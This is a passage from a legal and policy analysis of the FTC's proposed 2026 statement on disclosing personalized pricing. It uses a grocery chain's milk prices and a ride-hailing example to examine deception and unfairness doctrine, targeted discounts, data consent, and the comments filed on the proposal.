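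Arnold & Porter sees the use of sensitive data, or data that suggest a person is vulnerable, as a common thread. The FTC would probably bring cases involving such data first, but the disclosure isn't limited to vulnerable customers. For example, the FTC would expect a retailer to disclose that it had used a regular customer's frequent coffee purchases to set that customer's price.

The scenarios also help show what the FTC means by personal data. Public information about a person seems to count, since one scenario involves court filings, which are generally public records. Maryland's law, by contrast, excludes public information from its definition. Facts about what a customer has not done also seem to count, as in the scenario about competitors' apps.

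In the medical scenario, the destination is part of the ride the passenger requests. The company could presumably charge more because the hospital is far away or drivers are scarce, since the FTC accepts price differences that come from supply, demand and the ride itself. The concern is that the company charges more because it believes the passenger is in danger.

All seven scenarios assume the seller has not made an adequate disclosure. If the hotel told the mourner it had raised her rate because she was traveling to a funeral, the scenario would no longer apply. In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether such a fully disclosed price could still be unfair.

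In another footnote, the FTC says that all the examples in the document are offered "for discussion purposes only" and are not a comprehensive list of violations or "definitive statements of the Commission" about legality. The agency is firmer about its general principle that a failure to disclose is "likely" to violate Section 5, and it plans to use its enforcement resources accordingly. A company can therefore be fairly sure of the principle but less sure how it applies to a particular price. Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* describes the guidance on that point as limited.

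### Coupons, loyalty prices and price tests

None of the scenarios involves a price cut, although discounts are the best-documented form of personalized pricing. The FTC describes personalized prices as based on "analysis of consumers' personal data and resulting conclusions," such as what a person would pay or whether they are likely to compare prices. The FTC's press release uses a narrower definition, which mentions only what a company believes the person is willing to spend.

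Discounts that anyone can see and qualify for probably need no special disclosure. A grocery chain can offer every cardholder the same price without inferring anything about an individual, and customers who see a sign for an over-65 discount expect the price to depend on age.

Targeted coupons are harder to classify. If the chain sends Ben a dollar off because its model predicts that he will not otherwise buy, it has used his data to decide what he pays. Lawyers disagree about whether the proposal covers this:

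- Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) treats individual discounts, coupons and loyalty incentives as forms of personalized pricing that need the full disclosure. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) also includes loyalty programs and personalized offers.
- Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) stresses that the FTC makes no exception for genuine discounts, as a number of state bills do, and that the text applies to lower prices as well as higher ones.
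- InfoLawGroup puts coupons and loyalty discounts "probably not in the crosshairs," because the FTC does not address them. It is less confident about a retailer that lowers the listed price itself for certain customers.

The broad reading fits the FTC's words better. The FTC's principle covers any price that varies with personal data in a way buyers don't expect, whether the price goes up or down. But the FTC describes the harm as a higher price that the customer could have avoided, and Ben saves a dollar. A case over his coupon would be weak even if the chain should have disclosed how it chose him. BCLP also concludes that the FTC seems more concerned about price increases than decreases.

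The proposal does not explain what the chain should tell Ana, who gets no coupon. *Pricing 101* (2026), which summarizes a webinar for companies and predates the proposal, distinguishes targeted offers from surveillance pricing because the offers usually reduce a base price that applies to everyone. By that reasoning, Ana's $4.50 is not personalized, because everyone sees the same price before coupons. Yet the chain used her data to decide that she should pay the full amount. If the chain puts the disclosure only on the coupon, only Ben will learn about the personalization.

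Loyalty programs raise a similar question when members get different prices. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*, a seller would probably have to include a disclosure with any individual offer based on a member's purchase history. Arnold & Porter also warns that calling a price a "member" or "everyday" price may lead customers to believe that all members, or all shoppers, get it. Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) notes that the FTC draws no clear line between an ordinary loyalty discount and exploitative personalization.

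Discounts for abandoned carts fall in between. A shop might email 10% off to everyone who leaves shoes in an online cart for a day. This uses a record of what each person did, so the price arguably depends on personal data. But the shop applies the same rule to everyone and may not estimate what any individual would pay. Shoppers who have received such emails before may also expect them. The case for a disclosure is stronger if the shop uses each shopper's history to choose between 5% and 20% off, because customers cannot tell what the rule is.

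Random price tests fall outside the proposal if they use no personal data, because the disclosures the FTC asks for concern personalized prices. Instacart showed shoppers different prices for the same eggs, but said it assigned them to groups at random. Such a test still conflicts with the FTC's view that people expect to see the same price as other shoppers at the same place and time. The proposal would apply if a company used purchase histories to choose whom to test, or used the results to set individual prices.

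The FTC could still use Section 5 itself to bring a case over a random test, because its list of examples is not exhaustive. Its April notice on delivery platforms covers such tests more directly. In it, the FTC cites press coverage of Instacart's prices and proposes to address platforms that fail to disclose whether other customers see different prices for the same items. The FTC's press release lists this under "Personalized Pricing," even though the prices might differ for reasons unrelated to personal data. A rule like this could require a disclosure for the egg prices even if Instacart had assigned them at random, but it would apply only to food and grocery delivery.

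## Whether undisclosed personalized pricing is deceptive or unfair

The FTC's proposal cites no case in which the agency or a court found an undisclosed personalized price unlawful. The agency argues that Section 5 already covers the practice, based on older cases about advertising, encyclopedias and location data. The proposal's milk scenario is a useful test of that argument because the sums are small and the customer is not in distress.

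In the earlier example, a grocery chain's app charges Ana $4.50 for milk that costs most customers $4, because the chain's data show that several children live with her. The app gives no reason for the price.

Kelley Drye finds four possible violations in the proposal: suggesting that a price is the same for everyone when it is not, failing to disclose that it is personalized, misleading customers about the reason for it, and using their data without making sure they consented. The chain has said nothing false to Ana, so the first question is whether it can deceive her by staying silent.

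### When silence can deceive

The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) distinguished deception from unfairness. Gasoline could spray out of the company's tractors if a farmer loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot. Among about 1.3 million tractors, such accidents had killed at least one person and burned eleven others. The company knew about the danger for years before it warned farmers effectively. An administrative law judge found its silence both deceptive and unfair, but the commissioners agreed only that it was unfair.

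They distinguished two kinds of silence that can be deceptive from a third, the "pure omission," that cannot. In a pure omission, the seller says nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to his silence."

| Kind of silence | Example in the FTC's opinion | Equivalent for Ana's milk | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truth | Ads said Geritol relieved tiredness but not that most tiredness has causes it cannot treat | The app calls $4.50 a price based on her loyalty and leaves out her children | Yes |
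| Implied false claim | A publisher sells an abridged book without saying so | The app presents $4.50 as the store's price for everyone | Yes |
| Pure omission | A canning company does not mention its policy on trade with Chile | The app states a price, and Ana happens to assume that others see it too | No, but it may be unfair |

The buyer may be mistaken in all three cases. The legal result depends on whether the seller's words or conduct created the mistake.

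### What a price on a screen implies

The chain's app arguably makes an implied claim. The FTC has often treated merely offering something for sale as a claim about it. In *Peacock Buick*, a 1975 case that the FTC cites in its 1983 letter on deception, a dealer sold late-model used cars without properly disclosing that some had been rental or driver-education cars. The FTC held that when a late-model used car sells for close to its list price, some buyers will assume it was not used in those ways. An app page that looks like a shelf label could similarly lead Ana to assume that $4.50 is what the store charges for milk.

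But most of these cases concern the goods. Someone who buys an abridged book gets less than she expected, while Ana gets the milk she expected. In the tractor case, the FTC said that by offering goods a seller implies that they are reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards. Neither of these claims concerns what the neighbors pay. One of the older cases the agency listed does concern the deal itself, because the sellers had not told customers that they would sell the customers' contracts to a third party. But that sale affected the customers' own rights, and a neighbor's lower price does not affect Ana's.

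The FTC attributes shoppers' expectation of uniform prices to "longstanding practice" in retail. This causes a problem for the agency because it means Ana held the belief before she opened the app, so her case resembles a pure omission. Under the broader language of the FTC's 1983 letter, an omission can mislead if it leaves a "reasonable expectation or belief" uncorrected, which would cover Ana. But a year later, in the tractor case, the commissioners said that failing to correct a false belief the buyer already held is not enough for deception. The 2026 proposal follows the broader language and does not discuss the narrower rule. It cites the tractor case only as the place where the FTC reprinted its 1980 letter on unfairness.

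A court might still decide that the narrower rule does not protect the chain, because the reasons for that rule apply poorly to personalized pricing. The commissioners worried that consumers have endless misconceptions and that no seller could correct them all. The chain would have to correct only one, and that one matters only because of something the chain itself did. The commissioners also said that sellers do not usually stay silent on purpose. But a chain that builds software to find out who will pay more knows what it is leaving out and may profit from the omission.

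An older complaint, about liquefied petroleum gas, is closer to Ana's situation. The FTC (1975) alleged that customers paid increased prices believing they had not gone up, and so lost the chance to compare the new prices with competitors'. The case ended in a consent order, so no court ruled on the theory. The FTC also called the conduct "unfair or deceptive" without saying which it was.

### What shoppers believe and whether they would care

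Even if a price on a screen can imply that everyone sees the same price, the FTC would have to show that shoppers understand it that way. In *Leonard Porter*, which the FTC describes in the 1983 letter, the agency's lawyers alleged that a company selling unmarked products in Alaska misled buyers into thinking that Alaska Natives had made them there by hand. The FTC's own commissioners dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that buyers believed this. They said elaborate proof was unnecessary, but they would not infer the belief just from looking at the goods.

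The FTC's proposal lacks survey evidence, which the agency could gather by showing people a page from the app and asking what they think other customers pay. It would not need to show that most of them were misled, because misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. The letter does not say how large that minority must be.

The FTC's theory works best while shoppers are unaware of personalized pricing, so the result could change as news reports and New York notices make more of them aware. If the practice became common and well known, a seller could argue that reasonable shoppers no longer expect a uniform price.

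The FTC cites a 2020 study in which Anna Priester and colleagues found that people consider prices less fair when sellers set them for individuals using personal information than when they set them for broader groups. This suggests that Ana would care if she knew why her milk cost $4.50, but it is not evidence of what she believed when she saw the price.

The missing information must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect Ana's choice. The FTC argues that customers who know about personalized pricing can avoid a higher price by using private browsing or a virtual private network (which hides a device's location), by going to another retailer, or by not buying. Private browsing and a virtual private network would do little for Ana, who has to give her name and address to have milk delivered. But she could buy it elsewhere, and under the 1983 letter she does not need a good economic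 reason to do so. The FTC takes consumers' preferences as given, so it is enough that people like Ana would refuse to pay more than their neighbors. Ben, who sees $3.50, may be just as wrong about what others pay, but the truth would probably not change his decision.

The chain could also cite the FTC's promise to look closely before bringing deception cases over cheap, familiar products, because their sellers need repeat customers. But needing repeat customers keeps sellers honest only about things customers can find out. Ana will notice if the milk is sour, but she may buy it for years without learning what her neighbors pay.

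The chain might also argue that $4.50 is a fair price for delivered milk, but this defense is weak under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). A television commercial appeared to show shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered with sand. The Court held that this was deceptive whether or not the claim about the cream was true. Misrepresenting any fact is unlawful if it materially induces people to buy. The FTC would therefore not have to prove that the milk was worth less than $4.50.

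But the advertiser in that case had staged a false demonstration. The FTC cites the decision to support its claim that a merchant can deceive by failing to disclose personalization, yet the sentence it quotes is about sellers who "state falsely" that a product normally costs more. That sentence would apply to an app that showed Ana an invented price of $5, crossed out, beside her $4.50. It gives much less support to a case against an app that showed her only the $4.50 price.

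The U.S. Supreme Court also said that courts should give great weight to the FTC's judgment about what is deceptive. The agency judged the sandpaper commercial after a hearing, but it has only asserted its view of grocery prices in a proposal. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. That decision concerned legal interpretation, so courts have more room to defer to agency findings about how consumers understand an advertisement.

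### A misleading reason for the price

The FTC's case is much easier if the chain tells Ana something untrue about why she is paying $4.50. Suppose the app calls the $4.50 "your loyalty price." She will probably think it is a reward for shopping there, when the chain has raised the price because she has children. The FTC would not have to prove what shoppers generally expect, because the chain's words created the false belief.

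The U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937) supports this theory well. Sellers told people that they would get an encyclopedia free and pay only a reduced price for a loose-leaf update service, but that price was the regular price for both. The Court upheld the FTC's finding that this was unlawful and said that citizens have no duty to suspect the honesty of those they do business with. The chain could not defend itself by saying that Ana should have doubted the loyalty price.

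The encyclopedia sellers charged their regular price and pretended that it was special, while the chain in the milk scenario charges Ana a special price that she takes to be the regular one. The encyclopedia case therefore helps the FTC if the chain describes Ana's price as a favor, but it does not establish that a seller has to volunteer the truth.

A true explanation can also mislead. If the chain worked out from Ana's shopping that she had children, it could truthfully tell her that her price is "based on your past purchases," but she might think the price was a reward. The FTC could argue that this is a half-truth, like the advertisements for Geritol, because it leaves out the fact that would correct her impression. In the tractor case, the FTC explained half-truths by quoting a 1950 court decision, *P. Lorillard Co. v. FTC*, which called telling less than the whole truth "a well-known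 method of deception." In the 2026 proposal, it uses the same quotation to support full disclosure of personalized prices in general.

This gives sellers a reason to stay silent, because a chain that gives Ana a partial explanation may face a clearer deception claim than one that gives her none. The FTC noted a related problem in the tractor case, observing that a seller forced to disclose one fact may become less willing to volunteer others.

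The theory also applies in markets where everyone knows that prices vary. Suppose a ride-hailing company tells a passenger that her fare is high because of rain, when it actually raised the fare because she has no competitor's app on her phone. The company has misled her about the reason for the increase, even though she expected fares to change.

Subscriptions may come under a more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires a seller to disclose all material terms of a subscription before the customer provides payment information. The FTC mentions the act in a footnote. The law firm Steptoe (2026) thinks the FTC is suggesting that whether and how a seller used personal data to set the subscription price is itself a material fact. If so, the chain would have to tell Ana about a personalized fee for its delivery membership, whether or not it had to disclose personalized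 milk prices. The FTC itself says only that some of the violations it describes "may also violate" such laws.

### Higher than what price

If showing the $4.50 price without a disclosure is a pure omission, the FTC would have to show that the omission is unfair. The agency writes that a higher price due to personalized pricing may be a substantial injury. It does not say what the price must be higher than, and at least three baselines are possible.

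Ana pays $4.50 for milk, 50 cents more than most customers. Her loss may be different when measured against what the chain would charge if it could not personalize prices. If it would charge everyone $4.30, personalization costs her only 20 cents. She might also have shopped elsewhere if she had known that her price was personalized. If another store would have delivered the same milk for $4.20, she lost 30 cents because the chain did not tell her. If every other store charged $4.60, she would probably have bought from the chain anyway and lost nothing.

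The third comparison fits the FTC's theory best because the agency objects to the concealment. If the chain openly charged everyone $4.50, Ana would pay just as much, but the FTC would have no complaint under this proposal. Economists usually make the second comparison, which measures the effect of personalization itself. The result depends on which uniform price they choose for the comparison, as it did at ZipRecruiter.

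If Ana loses 30 cents a carton and buys two cartons a week, she loses about $31 a year. For 200,000 families like hers, the total would be more than $6 million, which could count as substantial because the FTC can add up small losses. But the FTC would need evidence of what those families would otherwise have paid, including the prices at other stores. The chain's sales records alone would not be enough. In the tractor case, the FTC said that unfairness cases usually involve harm that has actually happened, whereas a deception case needs only a likelihood of injury.

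### What Ana could have done

The chain would argue that Ana could easily have avoided the loss, since she saw the price before she paid it. The tractor case gives the FTC a partial answer. International Harvester argued that some farmers could have avoided injury by following their manuals, which told them not to open the fuel cap while the engine was hot. The commissioners disagreed, holding that people cannot reasonably avoid a danger if they know what precaution to take but not why it is necessary. One farmer testified that he regularly loosened the cap to stop the tank from hissing.

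Ana likewise knows how to compare prices but does not know that this chain has given her a special reason to compare them. The comparison with the farmers is limited, because few of them could have imagined a fountain of gasoline, while everyone knows that milk may be cheaper at another store. If Ana never compares prices, the chain can fairly say that she accepted the risk of paying too much.

The FTC lists three other steps that customers cannot take without a disclosure: changing the behavior that leads to a higher price, correcting inaccurate data, and preventing data collection. For example, the chain might charge a customer the family price for milk because he buys snacks for a youth club, even though he has no children. He cannot correct the mistake if he does not know about it.

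A disclosure might not be enough for him, though. The FTC writes that consumers may lack "the information or tools" to protect themselves, but the disclosure it describes would provide only information. If the chain offered no way to correct its records, the man could shop elsewhere or buy for the club without logging in, but he could not get the family label removed. A disclosure might make no practical difference to someone who cannot leave home and has only one delivery service available.

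### Which benefits count

The last part of the unfairness test is to weigh the benefits, and personalized pricing can have real ones. Ben may buy milk at $3.50 that he would not buy at $4, just as personalized fares led to more rides in the Prague simulations.

The FTC tries to avoid weighing these benefits against Ana's loss by arguing that sellers may be able to provide any benefits of personalization without concealing it. On this view, the practice being judged is the concealment, and Ben's discount cannot justify it because the chain could have offered him the discount openly. In its summary of the proposal, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) makes a stronger claim than the agency does, concluding that concealment "fails the unfairness balancing test."

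The argument is persuasive if the chain would keep personalizing prices after disclosing the practice. If it dropped personalized pricing to avoid annoying customers, Ana would save 50 cents at a uniform price of $4, but Ben would lose his discount. The concealment would then have been necessary for the benefit, and the FTC would still have to weigh that benefit against the harm. Whether disclosure would lead sellers to drop personalized pricing depends on how they and shoppers respond to it.

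The cost of giving the notice also counts. International Harvester spent about $2.8 million on its most effective warning campaign, which included letters to 630,000 customers. The FTC considered this expense justified because the campaign could have prevented burns and a death, but added that it would not impose millions of dollars in costs to prevent "a bruised elbow." Ana's loss is closer in severity to a bruised elbow, although many other customers may share it. Adding a line of text to an app is also far cheaper than mailing letters. The main expense may be producing an accurate explanation for each customer when the price depends on dozens of variables.

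In the tractor decision, the commissioners also warned more generally that the FTC should in most cases require sellers to disclose only core facts that virtually all buyers would consider essential, namely whether a product is fit for its purpose and whether it has significant hidden dangers. They allowed for a wider range of disclosures under the unfairness test than under the deception test, because the unfairness test requires the FTC to weigh the costs first. Even so, the fact that other people pay less for the same milk is fairly different from both kinds of information.

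### The comparison with credit and insurance

The FTC's comparison with lenders and insurers, which often have to explain worse terms to customers, is useful on one point. Someone who pays more because of an error in a credit report can correct the error only if she learns that the report affected her price. The man who buys snacks for a youth club needs a disclosure for the same reason.

The comparison with notices in lending and insurance does not help decide whether undisclosed personalized pricing is deceptive. Borrowers and drivers already expect lenders and insurers to consider their personal circumstances, so the purpose of the notices is not to correct a belief that everyone pays the same.

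The duties also come from specific laws, which Congress passed for credit and state legislatures passed for insurance. Neither Congress nor the FTC's proposal gives Ana a right to inspect the grocery chain's data about her. Legislatures often pass detailed rules for matters that a general law partly covers, so a seller would go too far in arguing that Congress would not have needed the credit law if Section 5 already required such explanations. But the credit law is at most evidence that such notices are sensible, and it does not extend the duty to groceries.

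The FTC Act limits how much weight the agency can give the comparison. The FTC may consider established public policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but it may not use them as "a primary basis" for that finding. The FTC quotes this limit in a footnote, so it evidently does not intend to rest its case on the comparison. It would have to use the facts about milk to prove that the practice injures consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

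### Data used without consent

The FTC's remaining theory concerns how the chain learned about Ana's children and whether it checked that she had agreed to have that data collected for pricing.

The FTC cites a statement by Ferguson, then a commissioner, in a pair of December 2024 cases against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which dealt in location data from phones. Ferguson dissented in part but agreed that a company could be liable for collecting, using and selling precise location data without sufficiently checking that people had consented to apps collecting it. The FTC also cites older complaints, including one over advertising software that the computer maker Lenovo had installed on laptops. According to that complaint, the software sat between users and every website they communicated with, without adequate notice or informed consent.

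The August proposal extends this reasoning in two ways. It covers personal data in general, while Ferguson was writing about precise location data, which can reveal visits to a clinic or a church. He also wrote about consent to the collection of data, but the FTC now asks whether the person consented to its collection for use in personalized pricing. A company that bought the data from someone else may find that hard to show.

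How well the theory fits Ana's case depends on where the data came from. If the chain bought her family details from a broker that had obtained them from a parenting app, and she never agreed to that, her case resembles the location-data cases. If the chain looked at her purchases of diapers and school snacks, she knows it keeps those records, and the FTC would have to argue that she never agreed to their use against her. The cases the FTC cites mostly involve collection that people didn't know about, so they support that argument less.

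The theory might even apply to Ben's discount if the chain used his data without permission. But the FTC cannot treat missing consent as a violation in itself, because the unfairness test requires a substantial injury. If the injury is the higher price, the FTC again has to choose a comparison price, and Ben has no claim. If the injury is the invasion of privacy, the FTC might have a case even if nobody paid more, but the case would resemble an ordinary privacy case.

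### Prices that a seller fully discloses

The FTC leaves open whether a fully disclosed personalized price can still be unfair, and the answer could differ between its seven scenarios.

Suppose the chain tells Ana clearly that her milk costs 50 cents more because she has several children. She may be angry, but the chain has not misled her. If there are other stores nearby, she can buy her milk there, and the FTC would struggle to show that she could not reasonably avoid the extra cost. In the tractor case, the agency said it does not ordinarily try to dictate particular social outcomes and wants consumers to be able to make their own decisions, as Ana can here.

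Disclosure would not help the passenger on her way to a hospital with a life-threatening condition if no other car could get there in time. The ride-hailing company could clearly tell her that it had added $30 because of her emergency, and she would still have to accept the fare. The FTC could then argue that she could not reasonably avoid the injury, even with complete information. But it could no longer argue that the company might have provided the same benefits openly, because the company had already disclosed the surcharge. It would have to weigh the harm from the surcharge itself against its benefits. A higher fare during a shortage can bring more drivers onto the road, but a surcharge based only on how ill the passenger seems may simply go to the company.

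## September 2026: objections to the proposal and the evidence on disclosure

Comments on the FTC's proposed statement closed on 25 September 2026. Technology and advertising groups said the proposal went too far, while consumer groups said it didn't go far enough. Much of their disagreement is about how people would react to learning that a seller had used their data to set a price. Industry groups fear that shoppers would turn down good offers, and consumer groups doubt that shoppers could avoid bad offers even with that information.

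### The lack of evidence

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy," according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026).

The FTC concedes part of NetChoice's objection, describing the extent of personalized pricing as poorly understood and its effects on consumers as unclear. But the agency does not have to show that a practice is common before it issues a policy statement or sues a seller. It can sue one grocery chain for misleading customers even if no other chain does the same. The objection is a reason for the FTC to spend its time on something else, but it does not undermine the legal argument.

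If personalized pricing is rare, the statement would cost most businesses little, because sellers that do not use personal data to set prices would have nothing to disclose. The burden would fall mainly on sellers that cannot tell whether the statement covers them. NetChoice could make a stronger complaint about timing, because the FTC did not order sellers to supply data on personalized pricing until late October, too late for anyone to use the results in a comment.

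Gilman (2026), in *Fine Print for Every Price*, also questions the FTC's evidence. He used to work at the agency and is now at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often skeptical of regulation. He objects to the FTC's claim that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalized pricing grows more sophisticated, pointing out that the papers the agency cites report both benefits and harms. One of them, by Ginger Zhe Jin, Liad Wagman and Mengyi Zhong, advises regulators to focus on market structure and competition instead of treating all personalized pricing alike. Gilman goes slightly too far when he writes that none of the papers appears to support the claim. Riders in the Prague simulations did lose about 2% of their surplus when the platform began to use their sensitivity to price, although the simulations covered only one route.

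The FTC makes this claim in the background part of the proposal and does not rely on it in the legal argument that follows, though Gilman calls it central to the agency's case for disclosure. A seller can deceive its customers even if personalized pricing benefits consumers as a group, so the deception theory does not depend on the claim. The effects on consumers matter more to an unfairness case, in which the agency has to weigh harms against benefits.

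### Whether sellers can tell what to do

Advertising trade groups told the FTC that its proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty," according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). As an example of what is unclear, Gilman asks how many consumers must expect a uniform price before a seller has to disclose a personalized one, and whether they must be a majority.

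The FTC's 1983 letter on deception answers part of his question, because misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to count as deception. A seller would still have to guess how large that minority is and what its customers believe. The seller could survey them, but the FTC has not said what kind of survey it would accept.

Gilman also complains that the FTC neither offers a safe harbor for sellers that disclose everything nor rules one out. The closest the FTC comes is an example of a notice about past purchases through the same account, which it considers likely to be enough. Sellers that use other kinds of data have no example to follow. InfoLawGroup suggested that retailers ask the FTC to clarify whether they need a notice when they lower their regular prices for some customers.

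These are real gaps, but withdrawing the proposal would not fill them. Section 5 would still apply, and sellers would know even less about how the FTC interprets it. The agency could instead define personal data, confirm that discounts open to everyone need no notice, and supply wording for common types of offer. It would have to avoid making the wording too simple, since customers in New York learn very little from the exact sentence that sellers there must display.

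Gilman warns that detailed disclosures could sometimes help competitors fix prices. The FTC's example of a good notice carries little risk of this, because a rival would learn from it that the chain uses customers' past purchases to estimate what they will pay, but not the formula or the prices that other customers see.

### Warning labels on discounts

In CCIA's *The FTC’s Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026), the trade association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, imagines a diner that has to print a warning beside its senior discount, explaining that it analyzed how income and shopping behavior change with age. Wagener expects many older people would then pass up the discount, and argues that the FTC would put a similar label on digital versions of such discounts.

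The diner would probably need no notice, because its discount is open to everyone above a certain age. The argument is stronger for Ben, whose price of $3.50 is personalized. If he reads that the price reflects his "estimated willingness to pay," he may suspect a trick and buy nothing. Wagener adds that lower-income households would lose the most, since they tend to be more sensitive to price and so receive more of these offers.

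Wagener writes that personalized pricing in American retail "overwhelmingly consists of personalized discounts." Personalized discounts are better documented than personalized increases, but nobody has counted either. He says that FTC staff found companies sending promotions and discount codes to specific shoppers, yet the staff's detailed examples were hypothetical. He also notes that more than 60% of ZipRecruiter's customers would have paid less under personalized pricing than under the best uniform price, but he does not mention that the other customers would have lost more in total than this group gained.

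A better notice could remove much of the problem that Wagener describes. Consumer Reports wants shoppers to know whether a price is higher or lower than the original or average price. Sixteen state attorneys general, led by those of New York and Tennessee (MediaPost, *State AGs Cracking Down On Customized Pricing*), asked for something similar in the FTC's separate proceeding on food delivery fees. They want companies to disclose how far a personalized price differs from a reference price and what factors and data are behind it, and to do the same for discounts. They also want any federal rule to be a minimum that states can exceed (Kelley Drye, *State AGs Deliver Input on FTC’s Food Delivery Fee ANPRM*, 2026).

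If Ben read that the chain had used his data to lower the price from $4 to $3.50, he would have less reason to refuse it. Ana would read that her data had raised the price from $4 to $4.50. Sellers could already add this information to the notice that the FTC describes, but the agency does not clearly require them to.

The difficulty is choosing the reference price. If the chain raised its listed price to $4.50 and sent coupons to everyone except people like Ana, it could truthfully tell her that she was paying the listed price. An average of what customers actually paid would be harder to manipulate. If 30% of customers paid $4.50 last month, 50% paid $4 and 20% paid $3.50, the average would be $4.05, and Ana would learn that she was paying 45 cents more than average, whatever price the chain listed.

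### The case for going beyond disclosure

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a joint comment with four other groups, including the National Consumers League and the Consumer Federation of America. The five groups argue that personalized pricing meets every part of the unfairness test and that disclosure alone cannot cure the harm. They write that a notice "does not lower the price charged, does not return the data collected," and gives consumers no realistic way to act on the information.

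The first point is true of the price Ana sees, but the chain might charge less next time if enough customers left. The second is true of data the chain already has, although Ana could stop adding to it. The third matters most legally, because the FTC cannot call an injury unfair if consumers could reasonably have avoided it. This point is convincing for someone who depends on a single delivery service, but less so for Ana, who can go to other stores.

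The five groups would also have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits. Most riders in the Prague simulations gained from personalized prices, although riders lost slightly on average. The FTC could more easily prove that a particular use of data is unfair than that every personalized price is unfair.

A second coalition supports the proposal but wants the FTC to extend it. Truth in Advertising, an advertising watchdog, explains in *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) that its joint comment uses one of the FTC's own examples, in which a ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a medical facility. The example is a good choice because a passenger in an emergency may have no time to look for another car. The watchdog is less careful with its evidence about current practice, writing that Instacart paused "personalized pricing practices"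 although the investigation it cites found only what look like random price tests.

*5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recommends that the FTC limit harmful uses of personal data and give people meaningful control over how sellers use their data to set prices. For example, the chain's app could let Ana switch off the use of her purchases to set her prices, so she could avoid the personalized price without changing stores.

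Consumer Reports prefers a ban, arguing that people should not have to read a detailed notice for every item to avoid paying more. This is a fair objection for groceries, since one online order can contain thirty products, each with its own price and perhaps its own explanation.

Some of these groups had asked for less in February 2026, when fifteen organizations, including EPIC and the National Consumers League (NCL), supported a petition for a rule requiring sellers to disclose personalized prices. EPIC (2026) called such a rule an important step. By May, NCL and EPIC (2026) were asking the FTC to prohibit personalized pricing throughout the economy. The August proposal is close to the February request, except that it would not be binding.

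### What a ban by rule would require

EPIC and its allies asked the FTC to consider a ban under Section 18 of the FTC Act. This section lets the agency write binding rules that define specific unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has to go through several steps:

1. It publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible approaches, and asks for comments.
2. If it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, it publishes the text of a proposed rule with its reasons and any alternatives. The public can comment again.
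3. It offers an informal hearing with limited rights of cross-examination.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation and an analysis of costs and benefits. Opponents can then challenge the rule in a federal appeals court.

NetChoice's objection would matter legally in this process. To show that a practice is prevalent, the FTC can cite its own past orders against it or other information indicating a widespread pattern. The proposal cites no order against an undisclosed personalized price, and the FTC's statement that the extent of the practice is not well understood would help opponents of a rule.

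EPIC also wants the agency to withdraw its assertion that it lacks authority to prohibit personalized pricing. The FTC wrote that Congress had not given it authority to do so "in all circumstances." This is correct, because a Section 18 rule can cover only practices that are unfair or deceptive. But the FTC could still ban some personalized prices, such as surcharges based on a medical emergency, if it proved they were unfair. Saying so would be useful, because a company fighting such a ban would probably quote the August statement against the agency.

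The FTC's rule against misleading fees gives an idea of how long a ban might take. The agency began work on it in October 2022, and it took effect in May 2025. Along the way, the FTC narrowed it from the whole economy to live-event tickets and short-term lodging. If the FTC started on personalized pricing in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, the rule would take effect in the summer of 2029, after the next presidential term had begun.

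The FTC may also fail to finish a rule. In August 2022 it published an advance notice on commercial surveillance and data security that covered personalized pricing among many other topics. Gilman recalls that two commissioners voted against the notice and one of them, Noah Phillips, accused the majority of trying to "recast the Commission as a legislature." The FTC collected comments until that November but never proposed a rule. Courts can strike down even a finished rule. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits.

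The FTC is further along on food delivery, because its April 2026 advance notice asked about personalized pricing. A rule for that industry would cover fewer sellers, but the FTC would also need to prove less.

A rule could instead limit how companies use data and leave prices alone. In its comments on the 2022 notice, EPIC (2022) argued that a company acts unfairly if it uses personal information beyond what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collecting it. Under this standard, the chain could use Ana's purchase records to handle a refund but probably not to raise her price. The FTC would not have to work out what she would otherwise have paid, though it would still need to prove some substantial injury.

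### How people react when they learn about it

Wagener and the FTC both cite a 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, which found that people consider individual prices less fair. The FTC uses it to support full disclosure, while Wagener argues that it shows why notices would scare people away. He adds that people with stronger privacy concerns reacted more negatively. The study supports both sides' assumption that shoppers would care about personalization, but it measured how fair people considered the prices, not whether they would buy or be better off after reading a notice.

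Wagener's evidence on buying comes from experiments by Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John. They found that disclosing how data is used can backfire when people learn that a company has inferred something they did not tell it about themselves. According to Wagener, intent to purchase fell by about a quarter when people learned that an offer was based on their browsing at another site. He concludes that around one in four consumers would reject a discount if they read that it reflected their estimated willingness to pay.

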